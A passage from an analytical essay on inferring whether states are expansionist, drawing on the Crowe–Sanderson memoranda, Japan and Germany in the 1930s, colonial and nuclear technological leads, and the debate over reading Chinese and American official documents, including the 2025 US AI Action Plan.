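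Sanderson's best argument was that if taking territory was immoral in itself, Germany's sins since 1871 were light compared with Britain's. He thought a foreigner reading the British press must see the empire as a giant sprawled across the globe, with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach "without eliciting a scream". Crowe had listed Germany's acquisitions without checking how often other powers, including Britain, did the same.

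Crowe replied in the margins that he had meant to show that 20 years of concessions had failed to win Germany's friendship, not to list German misdeeds. The two men were closer on policy than their tone suggests. Like Crowe, Sanderson opposed any important concession that brought nothing in return, and Crowe agreed that Germany should have room to expand where this would not harm important British interests.

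The war of 1914 did not settle the argument, because a government that felt surrounded might have gone to war as readily as one that sought dominance. Sanderson's forecast still looks poor, since he had written that it was contrary to reason for Germany to want a quarrel with Britain and had expected German manners to improve.

### Japan, 1931 to 1941

For most of the 1920s, Japan behaved like a status quo power. In the Washington treaties of 1922, it accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one and promised to respect China's independence and territory. *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, from Japan's official historical archive, JACAR, describes a policy of cooperation with the United States that all but one cabinet followed into the early Showa period, which began in 1926. An analyst in 1930 who relied on past conduct would have expected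 Japan to continue behaving this way.

On 18 September 1931 Japanese officers staged a small explosion on a Japanese-owned railway in South Manchuria, and the Japanese army there then attacked Chinese forces. Foreigners could not prove at the time that the explosion was staged, but they could see how quickly the army seized towns along the line. The Japanese government denied having any territorial designs in Manchuria. By the end of the year its troops had removed the last Chinese authorities in the south of the region, and early in 1932 they set up a puppet state, Manchukuo.

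Japan then revised its denials as its army advanced. In January 1933, as Japanese troops pushed into the neighbouring province of Jehol, the ambassador in Washington assured Henry Stimson, the US secretary of state, that Japan had no ambitions south of the Great Wall. Stimson reminded him that the ambassador had said the same about Manchuria a year earlier. According to Stimson's note, which the US State Department later published, the ambassador became flustered and answered that the situation had changed greatly.

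Japan also used force well outside the disputed region. Early in 1932, fighting spread to Shanghai, more than a thousand kilometres from Manchuria. Four Western governments proposed a five-point truce, which China accepted. According to *Japanese Conquest of Manchuria 1931-1932*, an American government history from the war years, Japan flatly rejected two of the points. One would have stopped further preparations for fighting, and the other would have opened talks on every dispute between the two countries, with neutrals taking part. Japan pulled most of its troops out of Shanghai that spring, and a cautious observer could fairly have counted that in its favour.

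A better test came from the League of Nations, which sent a commission under Lord Lytton to investigate. The commission found that the Japanese operations were not legitimate self-defence. It proposed that Manchuria govern itself under Chinese sovereignty, with a local police force replacing the armies and treaties protecting Japan's economic interests. A state seeking security for its railway and investments had good reason to bargain over these terms. Japan recognised Manchukuo before the report came out. When the League adopted the report in February 1933, the Japanese delegation walked out, and a month later Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

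The rights that Japan cited in 1931 came from treaties about South Manchuria. No treaty gave it a say in other countries' dealings with China, but in April 1934 its foreign ministry issued the Amau Statement, which warned other powers not to interfere with Japan's plans in China. The foreign minister told the American ambassador that he had not approved the statement, but the tribunal that tried Japan's leaders after the war, the IMTFE, found that it did represent Japanese policy. Japan had therefore publicly claimed regional hegemony more than three years before full-scale war with China began in July 1937. In December 1934 it also gave notice that it would end the naval limits.

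Japan widened its claim in later statements. In January 1938, as JACAR records, it declared that it would no longer deal with China's Nationalist government. In November the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, announced a "New Order in East Asia" made up of Japan, Manchukuo and China. After Germany defeated France and the Netherlands in 1940, the cabinet enlarged this to a Greater East Asia that included Indochina and Thailand. Japanese troops entered northern Indochina within weeks, partly to cut a supply route to the Nationalists. In 1941 they also occupied the south, although cutting the route did not require it.

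Fear and domestic politics partly explain Japan's conduct. Army officers acted in Manchuria without orders from the cabinet, and the Japanese ambassador told Stimson that no cabinet that favoured compromise there could survive. Japanese leaders also worried about Soviet power, Chinese nationalism and their dependence on imported oil. An analyst who blamed domestic politics in 1931 would have been largely right about the cause but wrong to expect restraint, because one cabinet after another accepted what the army had taken.

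Natalizia and Termine (2020), in *Tracing the modes of China's revisionism in the Indo-Pacific*, count at least 13 new territorial claims, five wars that Japan started and 33 lesser armed disputes in Japan's record from 1926 to 1941. Japan's defence budget grew by an average of 25.1 percent a year, compared with 12.4 percent for Britain, 10.2 percent for France and 8.8 percent for the United States. However, Japan's spending rose fastest once it was already at war in China.

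Under the same scheme, China had 52 lesser disputes and no wars from 1989 to 2019. That is about 1.7 disputes a year, compared with roughly two a year for Japan. The two countries differ clearly in their wars and new claims, but only slightly in how often they had lesser disputes.

### Germany, 1933 to 1939

Until March 1939, Adolf Hitler's government could defend each of its moves as either an escape from the unequal terms of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles or a step toward uniting German-speakers in one state. Many foreigners thought these arguments were fair.

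| Date | What Germany did | Ground it gave in public |
|---|---|---|
| October 1933 | Left the disarmament conference and the League | Equal treatment with other powers |
| March 1935 | Brought back conscription | Other countries had not disarmed |
| March 1936 | Sent troops into the Rhineland | German soil, and a French pact with Moscow |
| March 1938 | Annexed Austria | Union of German-speakers |
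| October 1938 | Took the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia | Self-determination for the Germans there |
| March 1939 | Occupied Bohemia and Moravia | Disorder, and danger to the remaining Germans |

Either an expansionist state or one with limited aims might have taken the first five steps. Other public evidence was mixed. Hitler's book *Mein Kampf*, on sale since 1925, called for land in the east for German settlers. But in January 1934 his government signed a ten-year promise not to use force against Poland, and he praised this agreement or the improved relations with Poland in speeches almost every year until January 1939. Observers could treat the book as old ranting or the promise as a trick. The record of a November 1937 meeting, at which Hitler told his commanders that he meant to take Austria and Czechoslovakia, would have helped them most, but it became public only after the war.

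The most informative moment before Germany occupied Prague came during the Sudeten crisis. On 15 September 1938 Hitler told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that he wanted the Sudetenland on grounds of self-determination. Chamberlain obtained French and Czechoslovak consent and returned a week later to offer it. Hitler replied that this was no longer enough. He demanded that German troops move in almost immediately, and he pressed Polish and Hungarian claims on Czechoslovakia as well. Hard bargaining might explain some of this, but his new demands after being offered the Sudetenland suggest that he wanted more than the territory he had first asked for.

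Four days after that meeting, Hitler (1938) promised in *German Assurance to Czechoslovakia of 26th September 1938* that once the Sudeten question was solved there would be "no more territorial problems for Germany in Europe". He added, "We don't want any Czechs!" He gave up nothing at the time by making the promise, but it gave observers something definite to check later.

On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied Prague, and the next day Hitler declared Bohemia and Moravia a German protectorate. Advance units had already seized two towns while the Czechoslovak president was still on his way to Berlin for talks. The inhabitants were overwhelmingly Czech, and the remaining German minority of about 250,000 already had unusual privileges. The territory had belonged to Austria, not the German Empire, before 1918, so Germany was not recovering land lost at Versailles. On 17 March Chamberlain said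 that the earlier changes could be defended to some extent on grounds of kinship or just claims, but that this one seemed to fall into a different category.

The occupation of Prague was strong evidence because it was very unlikely under either of the limited explanations. It also changed how observers should have read later claims. Germany's next demand on Poland was for Danzig, a German-speaking city, and would have resembled the demands of 1938 if taken alone. In April Germany renounced its naval agreement with Britain in a memorandum that *The British War Blue Book* reprints, and it cancelled the promise to Poland the same week. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, less than six months after the occupation of Prague, which had been the clearest sign. By then Germany controlled Czechoslovakia's arms factories and the mountain defences that had protected it.

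### Powers with a large technological lead

Japan and Germany expanded against opponents with similar weapons, while European powers in the nineteenth century often faced opponents who had nothing comparable. Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981) is the standard account of how technology made conquest cheaper. It puts the share of the world's land under European control or occupation at 35 percent in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914.

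Steamships carried guns up rivers that sailing ships could not easily enter. The iron steamer *Nemesis* did this in China during the Opium War, which ended in 1842 with Britain holding Hong Kong. Quinine protected Europeans from malaria. Fever killed about a third of the Europeans on a British expedition up the Niger in 1841. Those on an 1854 expedition took quinine daily, and all survived. Machine guns and modern rifles then allowed small forces to defeat large ones.

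On 2 September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener fought about 50,000 followers of the Khalifa, Sudan's ruler, at Omdurman. Kitchener had Maxim guns, artillery and gunboats on the Nile. His army had 48 men killed and fewer than 400 wounded. Estimates of the Sudanese dead range from about 10,000 to 12,000.

Much of what observers could see beforehand resembles the Japanese case. Britain had said since 1882 that its occupation of Egypt was temporary. When it sent troops into Sudan in 1896, it said it wanted to help Italian forces after their defeat by Ethiopia. Two and a half years later it was governing all of Sudan jointly with Egypt. *The return of Prometheus* (Natalizia and Termine, 2023) describes a similar course in Russia's expansion into Central Asia. In 1864 Russia's chancellor said the advance would stop at the frontier with Khokand. Russian forces took Tashkent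 in 1865 and Samarkand in 1868, and St Petersburg said that local commanders had made such conquests and that it had to accept them.

These empires behaved much like opportunistic states. They mostly respected one another's borders in Europe and conquered where resistance was weak. A local army with modern weapons could defeat them. Ethiopia's emperor had bought rifles and artillery, and his army destroyed an Italian one at Adwa in 1896. Governments seized land out of greed but also to keep rivals from taking it first, and the inhabitants lost it either way. Crowe said Britain had thought of occupying several places mainly to keep out France and its tariffs.

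The United States had a different kind of lead between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It did not use them for conquest. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, beginning with the mines. Inspectors would be able to go anywhere, and no government would be able to veto the punishment of a state that cheated. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the bombs first, and it insisted on keeping the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

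The Baruch Plan is consistent with both restraint and a desire for dominance. It would eventually have ended the United States' nuclear monopoly, which a state seeking dominance should have been reluctant to risk. But until then, every other country would have given up its bomb programme while the Americans kept theirs, and an American who expected Moscow to refuse could have supported the offer without expecting to give anything up. The plan is some evidence of restraint, but Soviet leaders had reason to distrust it.

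Some Americans wanted the United States to use its nuclear lead to attack first. In January 1946 Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unallied country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The government never adopted the idea. Calls for such an attack increased after the first Soviet test in August 1949. A year later the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his speech. The air force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, for advocating a preventive attack. That September President Truman told the country that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

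This restraint is weaker evidence of contentment than it looks, because even a United States that wanted to conquer the Soviet Union might well have decided against trying. In mid-1948 it had only about 50 bombs, none of them assembled, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. American forces had also shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

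American conduct towards weak countries is more informative, because fear of retaliation did not hold the United States back there. It gave the Philippines independence in July 1946, on the date it had promised before the war, although it kept large bases and trade privileges. It also took over Japan's former Pacific islands under a UN trusteeship and governed Okinawa until 1972. These were small gains in land for such a powerful country, but its influence grew much more. By 1949 it had led the founding of the postwar financial institutions, formed alliances in the Americas and western Europe, and acquired bases far from home. Many European governments had asked for its protection, but it could still set the rules where it had been invited. The record therefore suggests that American territorial ambition was low in those years and hegemonic ambition was considerably higher.

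A large lead had different effects in the colonial and nuclear cases, so a lead in AI does not by itself predict conquest. The cases do suggest watching how the leading state treats countries that cannot retaliate.

### Signs that recur

Four signs appear in several of these histories. Each of them also appears in states that were not expanding, although reliable counts are scarce.

- **Claims that grow after each gain.** This fits Japan, Nazi Germany, Russia in Central Asia and Britain in Sudan. States that gain nothing cannot show it, so it gives few false alarms about them, but for the same reason it usually reveals expansion that has already begun. It also says little about where expansion will stop. Prussia enlarged itself through three wars between 1864 and 1871, and Bismarck then fought no more wars in Europe.
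- **Force used beyond the disputed area.** Japan did this at Shanghai and in Indochina, and Germany did it at Prague. Frightened states do it too. Britain occupied neutral Iceland in 1940 to keep the Germans out, and in 1941 Britain and the Soviet Union invaded Iran to secure a supply route. All these forces eventually left, though the Soviet Union delayed its withdrawal from Iran. Whether the troops leave once the danger has passed is therefore more telling than whether they arrived.
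- **Withdrawal from binding limits.** Japan and Germany both left the League and ended their naval agreements. Security seekers also leave treaties. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the convention banning anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia.
- **Refusal of compromises that would meet security needs.** Japan refused Lytton's terms, and Hitler raised his price after Chamberlain had met it. But the two sides often disagree about whether an offer really provides security. In 1939 Finland refused a Soviet proposal to exchange land near Leningrad for a larger area elsewhere, and Finland was the country in danger.

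A rough count is possible for departures from the League. Sixty-three countries were members at some point, and 15 had given notice of leaving by the end of 1939. Japan, Germany, Italy, Hungary and the Soviet Union were the members that most clearly took land by force or threats in the 1930s. The first four gave notice, and the League expelled the Soviet Union. Of the other 58 members, 11 gave notice, ten of them Latin American republics. The likelihood ratio is 4/5 divided by 11/58, or about 4.2, so a notice of leaving would raise a 20 percent estimated probability of expansion to about 51 percent.

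The figure comes from one institution in one period, and the list of expansionists is debatable. Paraguay, for instance, left the League while fighting Bolivia over the Chaco region, but counting it as an expansionist changes the ratio only slightly, to about 4.7. Timing is a bigger problem, because Japan, Italy and Hungary had all started to expand before they gave notice of leaving. Only Germany's departure came early enough to serve as a warning.

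Someone who studied only the expansionists would have found that four out of five left, and might have concluded that leaving was a near-certain sign of expansionism. This is selection bias. A likelihood ratio compares how common a sign is among aggressors with how common it is among other states. A study that starts from known aggressors can estimate only the first, because its sample leaves out the states that showed the same sign and did not become aggressors.

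*The return of Prometheus* similarly complains that research on revisionist states focuses heavily on those that ended up in great wars. Natalizia and Termine examine six cases between 1814 and 1936 in which Britain faced a more careful challenger. They judge that Britain succeeded in managing the United States, Russia and France but failed with Japan and with Italy, both before and under fascism. They count a case as a success if the British-led order survived, even if the challenger expanded. The United States, for example, took about half of Mexico's territory in those years. All six challengers wanted to change something, so the comparison helps separate reckless challengers from cautious ones, but it can't show how often a contented state would look the same.

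Lists of known aggressors also leave out governments that wanted to expand but never had the chance. If strong neighbours deterred a government in 1910 or 1930, historians may have classed it as peaceful, and the warning signs it gave then count as false alarms. This error makes the signs look less reliable than they are, while studying only known aggressors makes them look more reliable, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

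## Reading what governments say

Peaceful declarations are almost worthless as evidence of a government's aims, but governments also write plans for their officials, textbooks for their schools and strategies for their ministries. Lying in these documents is riskier, because officials who believe the lie may act on it. Specialists on China have argued since 2025 over how much such writing reveals, mostly because of one large study of Chinese speeches and newspaper articles. Researchers can test American documents in the same way, and some are blunter than anything the Chinese government publishes.

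### Authority, audience, wording and money

Analysts rank official texts by authority before they compare them. In China, the most authoritative text is the report that the Communist Party's leader delivers to the party congress every five years. ChinaTalk's *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* describes it as the basis for all other party documents. The leader's other speeches come next, followed by the People's Daily (the newspaper of the party's Central Committee) and Qiushi (the party's policy magazine). Articles by professors rank well below these. Rush Doshi, who later helped to run China policy in Joe Biden's White House, explains in *The long game* (2021) that the party's decisions are also ranked, with a "line" above a "guideline" and a "guideline" above a "policy".

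A high-ranking text is better evidence because more people had to agree on its wording. The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping's "New Era"* describes drafting and coordination that take several years. Answers at a press conference don't go through that process. In April 2013, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called the Senkaku Islands, which Japan governs and China claims, a "core interest", Beijing's term for matters on which it will not compromise. The ministry's published transcript had a vaguer answer, so an analyst who relied on it would have recorded a smaller claim than one who relied on the remark.

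In Washington, a law or a signed presidential order outranks a strategy document, which outranks a senator's speech. The ranking is less dependable there because a president may contradict a strategy within days of signing it.

Officials may also tell foreigners one thing and their own people another. *Party Messaging Belies International Outreach* (Hope, 2026) compares the two in China in January 2026. That month Xi Jinping received the leaders of South Korea, Canada and Ireland and spoke of cooperation and mutual benefit. Over two weeks that month, the People's Daily ran almost 40 articles on the United States, its allies and other Western democracies, describing America as a dangerous power in decline and most of the others as troubled. Hope gives more weight to the domestic message because the Communist Party expects its more than 100 million members to absorb it. American forces had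 just captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which probably sharpened the contrast.

A change in wording is often more useful than the wording itself. In September 1989 Deng Xiaoping warned senior colleagues that plenty of people in the world wanted to harm China, and China Leadership Monitor points out that each of his successors said something similar. Another such warning is therefore not news, but a new phrase in a high-ranking text may be, especially if it appears soon after an event abroad. How often a message appears also matters, because editors in China repeat things on purpose. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media, describes how six handshakes at one summit became six separate reports on the front page of the People's Daily.

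Phrase counts can mislead. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a search for *minzhu*, "democracy", also finds places where *renmin*, "people", comes before a word beginning with *zhu*. China Media Project found one such false match in a party text. It also found uses of "democratic" that had nothing to do with elections, such as a call for a world less dominated by the West. Counts also depend on how much a newspaper publishes. According to the Mercatus Center, the People's Daily cut its foreign coverage after 2013 from more than 14,000 articles a year to fewer than 7,000. A phrase that appeared once in every hundred foreign articles would have fallen from about 140 uses a year to about 70 without any change in policy. Analysts therefore need to divide each count by the number of articles.

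Analysts also compare what governments say with what they spend and do. Doshi looks for evidence of a strategy in authoritative texts, in institutions capable of carrying it out, and in the state's conduct. In June 2026 China published a 45-page white paper on reforming global governance. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes China as balancing global ambitions with financial restraint. A government that wants a larger say in world institutions but will not spend much to get it may have modest aims, or it may be waiting until leadership costs less, as an opportunistic state would.

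Foreign scholars rely on published texts partly because they lack better sources. Kardon (2025), introducing a Carnegie Endowment collection of essays on the party, warns that reliable Chinese sources are becoming harder to access.

### A count of Chinese words

Many officials and scholars in Washington believe that China wants to replace the United States as the leading power and to take more territory. Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, set out to test this belief against about 12,000 Chinese articles and more than 300 speeches by Xi. They drew on the People's Daily, Qiushi and the speeches of senior officials, and used a computer to follow three expressions over time:

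- "Struggle" (*douzheng*), which foreigners often take as a call to fight them. A review on the website of the podcast Sinica summarises the finding that the word overwhelmingly refers to problems at home, such as corruption and poverty.
- "The East is rising and the West is declining", which Xi has used since 2021. It appeared in only 32 People's Daily articles.
- "No intention to replace the United States", which often follows soon after the line about East and West when Xi uses it.

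Some of the counts come from a companion article in Foreign Affairs, *What China Doesn't Want* (2025). Xi mentioned the United States in 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024, and their main theme was cooperation. The three scholars also closely read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers, Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi, in Chinese and in translation. They found no mention of wanting to become a hegemon that sets global rules on its own. They interpret the line about East and West as describing a trend, not setting a goal. Xi used it in a 2023 internal speech to praise his economic policies. He held them up as an example to developing countries but added that China's model could not be exported.

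Kang and colleagues conclude that China is a status quo power whose aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited". The aims are unambiguous because Chinese leaders keep naming the same things: borders, sovereignty, the party's rule and foreign trade. They are enduring because nearly all date back at least to the nineteenth century, under the Qing dynasty. In 1895 the Qing official Li Hongzhang told Japan that Taiwan was a province and could not be ceded, and Mao Zedong said much the same in 1958. They are limited because China has become far richer without asking for more. The Qing empire covered 13 million square kilometres at its height and today's China covers about 9.4 million, yet Beijing does not demand the lost land back from Mongolia, Russia and others.

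The three scholars argue from this that the American military build-up in the Pacific is unnecessary and may provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. CGTN's *U.S. study challenges Washington's view of China's rise* (2025) soon publicised the study for English-speaking audiences. The coverage is no reason to doubt the study, because Chinese state media would welcome such a finding whether it was right or wrong.

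The counts are good evidence that the party does not tell its members to seek mastery of the world, but weaker evidence that it does not want to set the rules for others. In Chinese political language "hegemony" is a term of abuse, and the constitution commits the country to opposing it. A Chinese leader is therefore unlikely to admit to seeking hegemony, whatever the country's aims, just as an American president is unlikely to admit to wanting an empire.

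Milder language is easier to find. In his report to the 2017 party congress, Xi said that by mid-century China would be "a global leader in terms of composite national strength and international influence", in the official English version. The Chinese can also mean one of several leading countries, so the sentence is far from a claim to rule. But a congress report is the highest-ranking kind of text the party produces, and a phrase that appears there once may matter more than 32 newspaper articles.

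### The letters of 2026

In summer 2026 the journal printed four letters about the study, along with a reply by Kang, Wong and Chan, under the title *Correspondence: The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (2026). Doshi wrote one of the letters, and Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou of the Swedish Defence University wrote another.

Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object to the counting itself because Chinese officials usually criticize the United States through euphemisms such as "certain countries" and "Cold War mentality". A search for the country's name therefore misses much of the criticism. The 176 speeches that do name it are likely to be friendlier than Xi's speeches as a whole, since diplomats name a country when they want to be polite to it.

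Other samples look harsher. The Wilson Center's *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda* covers 1,776 People's Daily editorials about America from 2004 to 2023. One of their three main messages was that America is a dangerous hegemon seeking to harm China and others, and all three became more aggressive from about 2018. Editorials and leaders' speeches serve different purposes, so both findings can be correct.

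Hostile editorials correct the friendly picture in the speeches, but they do little to show whether China is expansionist or frightened. A government that meant to replace the United States would print them, and so would one that feared it. Scobell and He (2026) argue that fear drives Beijing. They find no plan for world domination, and describe an instinctive belief among Chinese leaders that Washington wants to break up China and end Communist rule. They say these leaders feel secure for now but worry much more about the medium term.

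Jamie Gruffydd-Jones makes the simplest objection, that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and his co-authors concede in the article that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but answer that the words are at least what the government wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that leaders may not believe what they teach the public.

In *We want to know what China wants*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the political scientist Minran Liu recounts a letter in which Doshi accuses the study of cherry-picking evidence and treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Silence about hegemony would be strong evidence against wanting it only if a China that wanted hegemony would probably talk about it. Writing in Asia Times, Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu gives a reason to think it would not. Chinese officials never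 announce that they intend to bully a neighbour or hack a foreign company, yet both happen. The official record leaves out whatever sounds dishonourable, and a wish to dominate would sound especially dishonourable.

Roy also argues that an "inward-looking" China is not necessarily "harmless". Mao was worried about his new government's survival when he sent troops into Korea in 1950. In 2020, largely to protect its leaders' reputation, China punished Australia's exporters after Canberra asked for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Roy thinks most of China's neighbours fear that Beijing will gain a veto over their policies. Evidence that China does not plan to conquer them cannot settle whether it will gain that veto.

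In the correspondence, the critics argue that even if China's goals have stayed the same, it now pursues them faster and accepts more risk as its power grows. A rich state can enforce claims that a poor one can only make. Phrase counts are bad at detecting this shift, since the phrase stays the same while the means change.

Liu, who does not take Kang's side, asks the critics what evidence would persuade them that China's aims are limited. No evidence could if they count arms, anger at American deployments and fear of containment all as signs of ambition. Pekingnology, the newsletter that published *What Does China Want?*, suggests a more testable approach, which is to map the issues over which Beijing will use coercion and watch whether it adds to the list or only enforces the existing one harder. A 2011 Chinese white paper that defined the country's core interests gives analysts a baseline.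 If a party congress report added another country's choice of allies or suppliers to those interests, it would seriously weaken Kang's thesis. Twenty more years without additions, while China's power kept growing, would be hard for Doshi to explain.

### The case for a strategy of displacement

Doshi based *The long game* on memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior Chinese officials, which he gathered from libraries, bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Chinese online shops. Many of these sources describe closed meetings, so their authors had less reason to shape their accounts for foreign readers.

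Doshi argues that a rising state can displace a hegemon without war. The rising state first weakens the hegemon's means of controlling it, which he calls blunting. It then builds its own control over others through threats, rewards and a reputation for rightful leadership. Once it has done enough of both in its own region, it can try both worldwide. He finds that China moved from one stage to the next when events changed its leaders' view of American power.

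| Period | Events | Official wording | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–2008 | Tiananmen, the Gulf War, the Soviet collapse | "Hiding capabilities and biding time" | Built submarines, mines and missiles to keep the US Navy away; joined regional bodies and slowed them down |
| 2008–2016 | The global financial crisis | "Actively accomplish something" | Bought aircraft carriers; launched its own development bank and the Belt and Road |
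| Since 2016 | Brexit, Trump's election, the pandemic | "Great changes unseen in a century" | Seeks to lead global institutions and new technologies, with a military able to operate worldwide |

China's official wording, weapons and diplomacy change together, soon after the same events. This would be unlikely if each ministry were simply following its own interests, so it is good evidence that China coordinates its foreign policy.

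The evidence is less decisive about China's aim. A frightened state would also do what China did in the first stage, and Doshi himself traces that stage to a sharp rise in the threat that Chinese leaders saw from the United States. The second stage separates the explanations better, because a state that only wants to be left alone has less use for aircraft carriers and a new regional order. The third stage matters most, but its wording is ambiguous, since "great changes unseen in a century" is a forecast rather than a stated goal. China Leadership Monitor's *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline* notes that many outsiders think the belief in American decline explains a Chinese drive to become the new hegemon. But a leader who thinks a rival is declining may equally decide to do nothing.

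Doshi's introduction sketches the world order that China would build, in which American forces would leave Japan and Korea and China would have "partial hegemony" over much of the developing world. His boldest image, of China surrounding the world's industrial centres from the countryside, comes from popular Chinese writers, and he notes that more authoritative sources are less sweeping. The prediction that the United States would decline into something like a Latin American republic comes from an American essayist, Michael Lind. So higher-ranking sources use milder language. Both Kang and Doshi would expect this, and Doshi could explain it by saying that senior officials are more careful than bloggers.

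Together, the two bodies of work suggest that China wants much more influence in Asia than it has, and would like the United States to have less. They leave open how far this extends beyond Asia and whether China is driven more by fear or by ambition.

### What "dominance" means in American documents

Kang and colleagues observe that American leaders of both parties constantly talk about primacy and indispensability, and that Chinese speeches contain nothing comparable. If official statements directly revealed a state's aims, we would conclude that the United States seeks hegemony and that China is satisfied with its position.

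Donald Trump's administration published two good examples in 2025. The AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July, opens with a statement by Trump that calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The officials who signed the introduction added that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The National Security Strategy, released in December, announced a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 policy that warned European powers against new colonies in the Americas.

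"Dominance" could mean a large share of the market, safety from attack, or rule over others. Trump's administrations use the word freely. "Energy dominance" has been their slogan for producing and exporting more oil and gas, and the word also appears in the 2025 strategy, applied to finance. The word alone is therefore weak evidence, and the sentences around it are more useful. Counting its uses would exaggerate American ambition, just as counting mentions of "the United States" understates Chinese hostility.

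| Meaning | Wording that would point to it | Wording in the two documents |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | Sales targets, with buyers free to go elsewhere | Exports of complete AI packages to countries "willing to join America's AI alliance" |
| Security | A named danger, and a level of strength that would be enough | Keeping advanced chips from adversaries, but no level that would be enough |
| Rule over others | Duties for third countries, and penalties for refusing | Tariffs and trade rules against allies whose companies replace banned American sales; limits on who may own key assets in the Americas |

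Most of the Action Plan fits the first two meanings. It promotes factories, power stations and exports, and it presents China as a military and commercial rival. The word "unchallenged" goes beyond both meanings, because a company with a large market share still has challengers and a state can be safe without being unchallenged. The passage on allies goes further. The Action Plan calls on friendly governments to adopt American export controls and proposes to penalise them if they let their own companies supply what the United States restricts. A government that makes rules for other states and punishes those that break them is exercising hegemony in that field, whatever its motive.

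China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. That goal would worry any competitor, but it imposes no duties on anyone else.

The National Security Strategy is clearer. It says that the United States "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself", and it mocks earlier American elites for wanting it. But it seeks "preeminence" in the Western Hemisphere, where it would deny outside competitors the ability to base forces or "to own or control strategically vital assets". It also wants the countries most dependent on Washington to reserve contracts for American companies. A Peruvian government that sold a port to a Chinese company would be breaking a rule made in Washington. This is an open claim to regional hegemony, and it resembles Japan's Amau Statement of 1934, which also warned outsiders away from dealings with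 a neighbour.

The motive may still be defensive. A Chinese-run port could serve Chinese warships, and the strategy gives security as its reason. The part about contracts is harder to explain as defense. In January 2026 a People's Daily commentary attacked the "new Monroe doctrine", and Hope quotes its charge that Washington "demands spheres of influence rather than sovereign equality". Although the charge is hostile propaganda, it describes the strategy's text fairly accurately.

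Talk of dominance is weaker evidence that a government seeks to rule others when it comes from American politicians than when it comes from Chinese officials. American politicians lose little by talking this way, because many voters like it, while a Chinese official who did so would be contradicting half a century of doctrine. An American government that does not seek to rule others is therefore more likely to talk of dominance than a Chinese government that does not. Analysts can misuse this difference to excuse their own side. One safeguard is to decide in advance which wording would count as evidence, such as mention of penalties for third countries, and then look for it in both governments' statements.

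### Peaceful words and what it costs to break them

The main objection to reading peace into official texts is that few states have announced a wish for hegemony before seeking it, as a reader of Pekingnology remarked. Britain talked of protecting trade, Japan of freeing Asia from Western empires, and other aggressors of reuniting their people or recovering lost land. The reader suspected that Chinese discourse would look much the same whether or not Beijing sought hegemony. The record of the 1930s supports the objection, since Japan and Germany both denied having further claims shortly before they made them. Talk of lost land is no more reassuring, because a state with only one old grievance and a state that will soon raise another can both use it.

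Kang and his co-authors give a reason to take China's disavowal of hegemony seriously even if its leaders are insincere. Chinese schools teach pupils from the primary years onwards that their country does not seek hegemony, and the party teaches its members the same. Pekingnology argues that such a widely taught narrative "becomes a constraint as well as a message", because leaders who visibly contradicted it would suffer politically. This argument applies Fearon's idea of tying hands to a doctrine.

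In November 1938 Hitler told German journalists in private that circumstances had forced him to talk of peace for years. He complained that this had given Germans the wrong impression, and he wanted the press to prepare them for the use of force. So his peaceful talk at home did make it harder to prepare the country for war, but evidently not much harder, because he invaded Poland ten months later.

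Chinese history shows how a government can break a public commitment without any punishment. In 1974 Deng told the United Nations that if China ever became a superpower and bullied others, the world's people should oppose it and help the Chinese people overthrow it. Five years later China invaded Vietnam, in what the government still calls a counterattack in self-defence. Chinese troops left within a month, which fits Deng's doctrine better than the invasion did. But Fearon's mechanism works only if an audience can punish leaders for breaking their commitments, and no one in China was in a position to do that.

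What a government teaches its citizens may be most useful for showing which actions it could easily justify to them. Chinese textbooks present Taiwan as part of China and Vietnam as a foreign country, so an attack on Taiwan would not contradict what pupils have learned, but annexing Vietnamese provinces would need a lot of explanation. China's peaceful doctrine is therefore some evidence against conquest beyond its existing claims, but almost none against the use of force within them.

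The effect is small in an example with invented numbers. Suppose again that a state has a 20 percent chance of being expansionist, and that 60 percent of expansionist states teach peace at home, compared with 80 percent of other states. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, so learning that a state teaches peace at home lowers the chance that it is expansionist to about 16 percent.

The number of articles hardly matters. Ten peaceful articles that follow a line approved by one propaganda department should count roughly as one piece of evidence, and so should 12,000. If an analyst treated the ten as separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 0.75, the chance would wrongly fall to about 1 percent. An analyst can use a large sample to establish precisely what the line is, but learns little more about whether the leaders mean it.

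### When a statement of ambition is strong evidence

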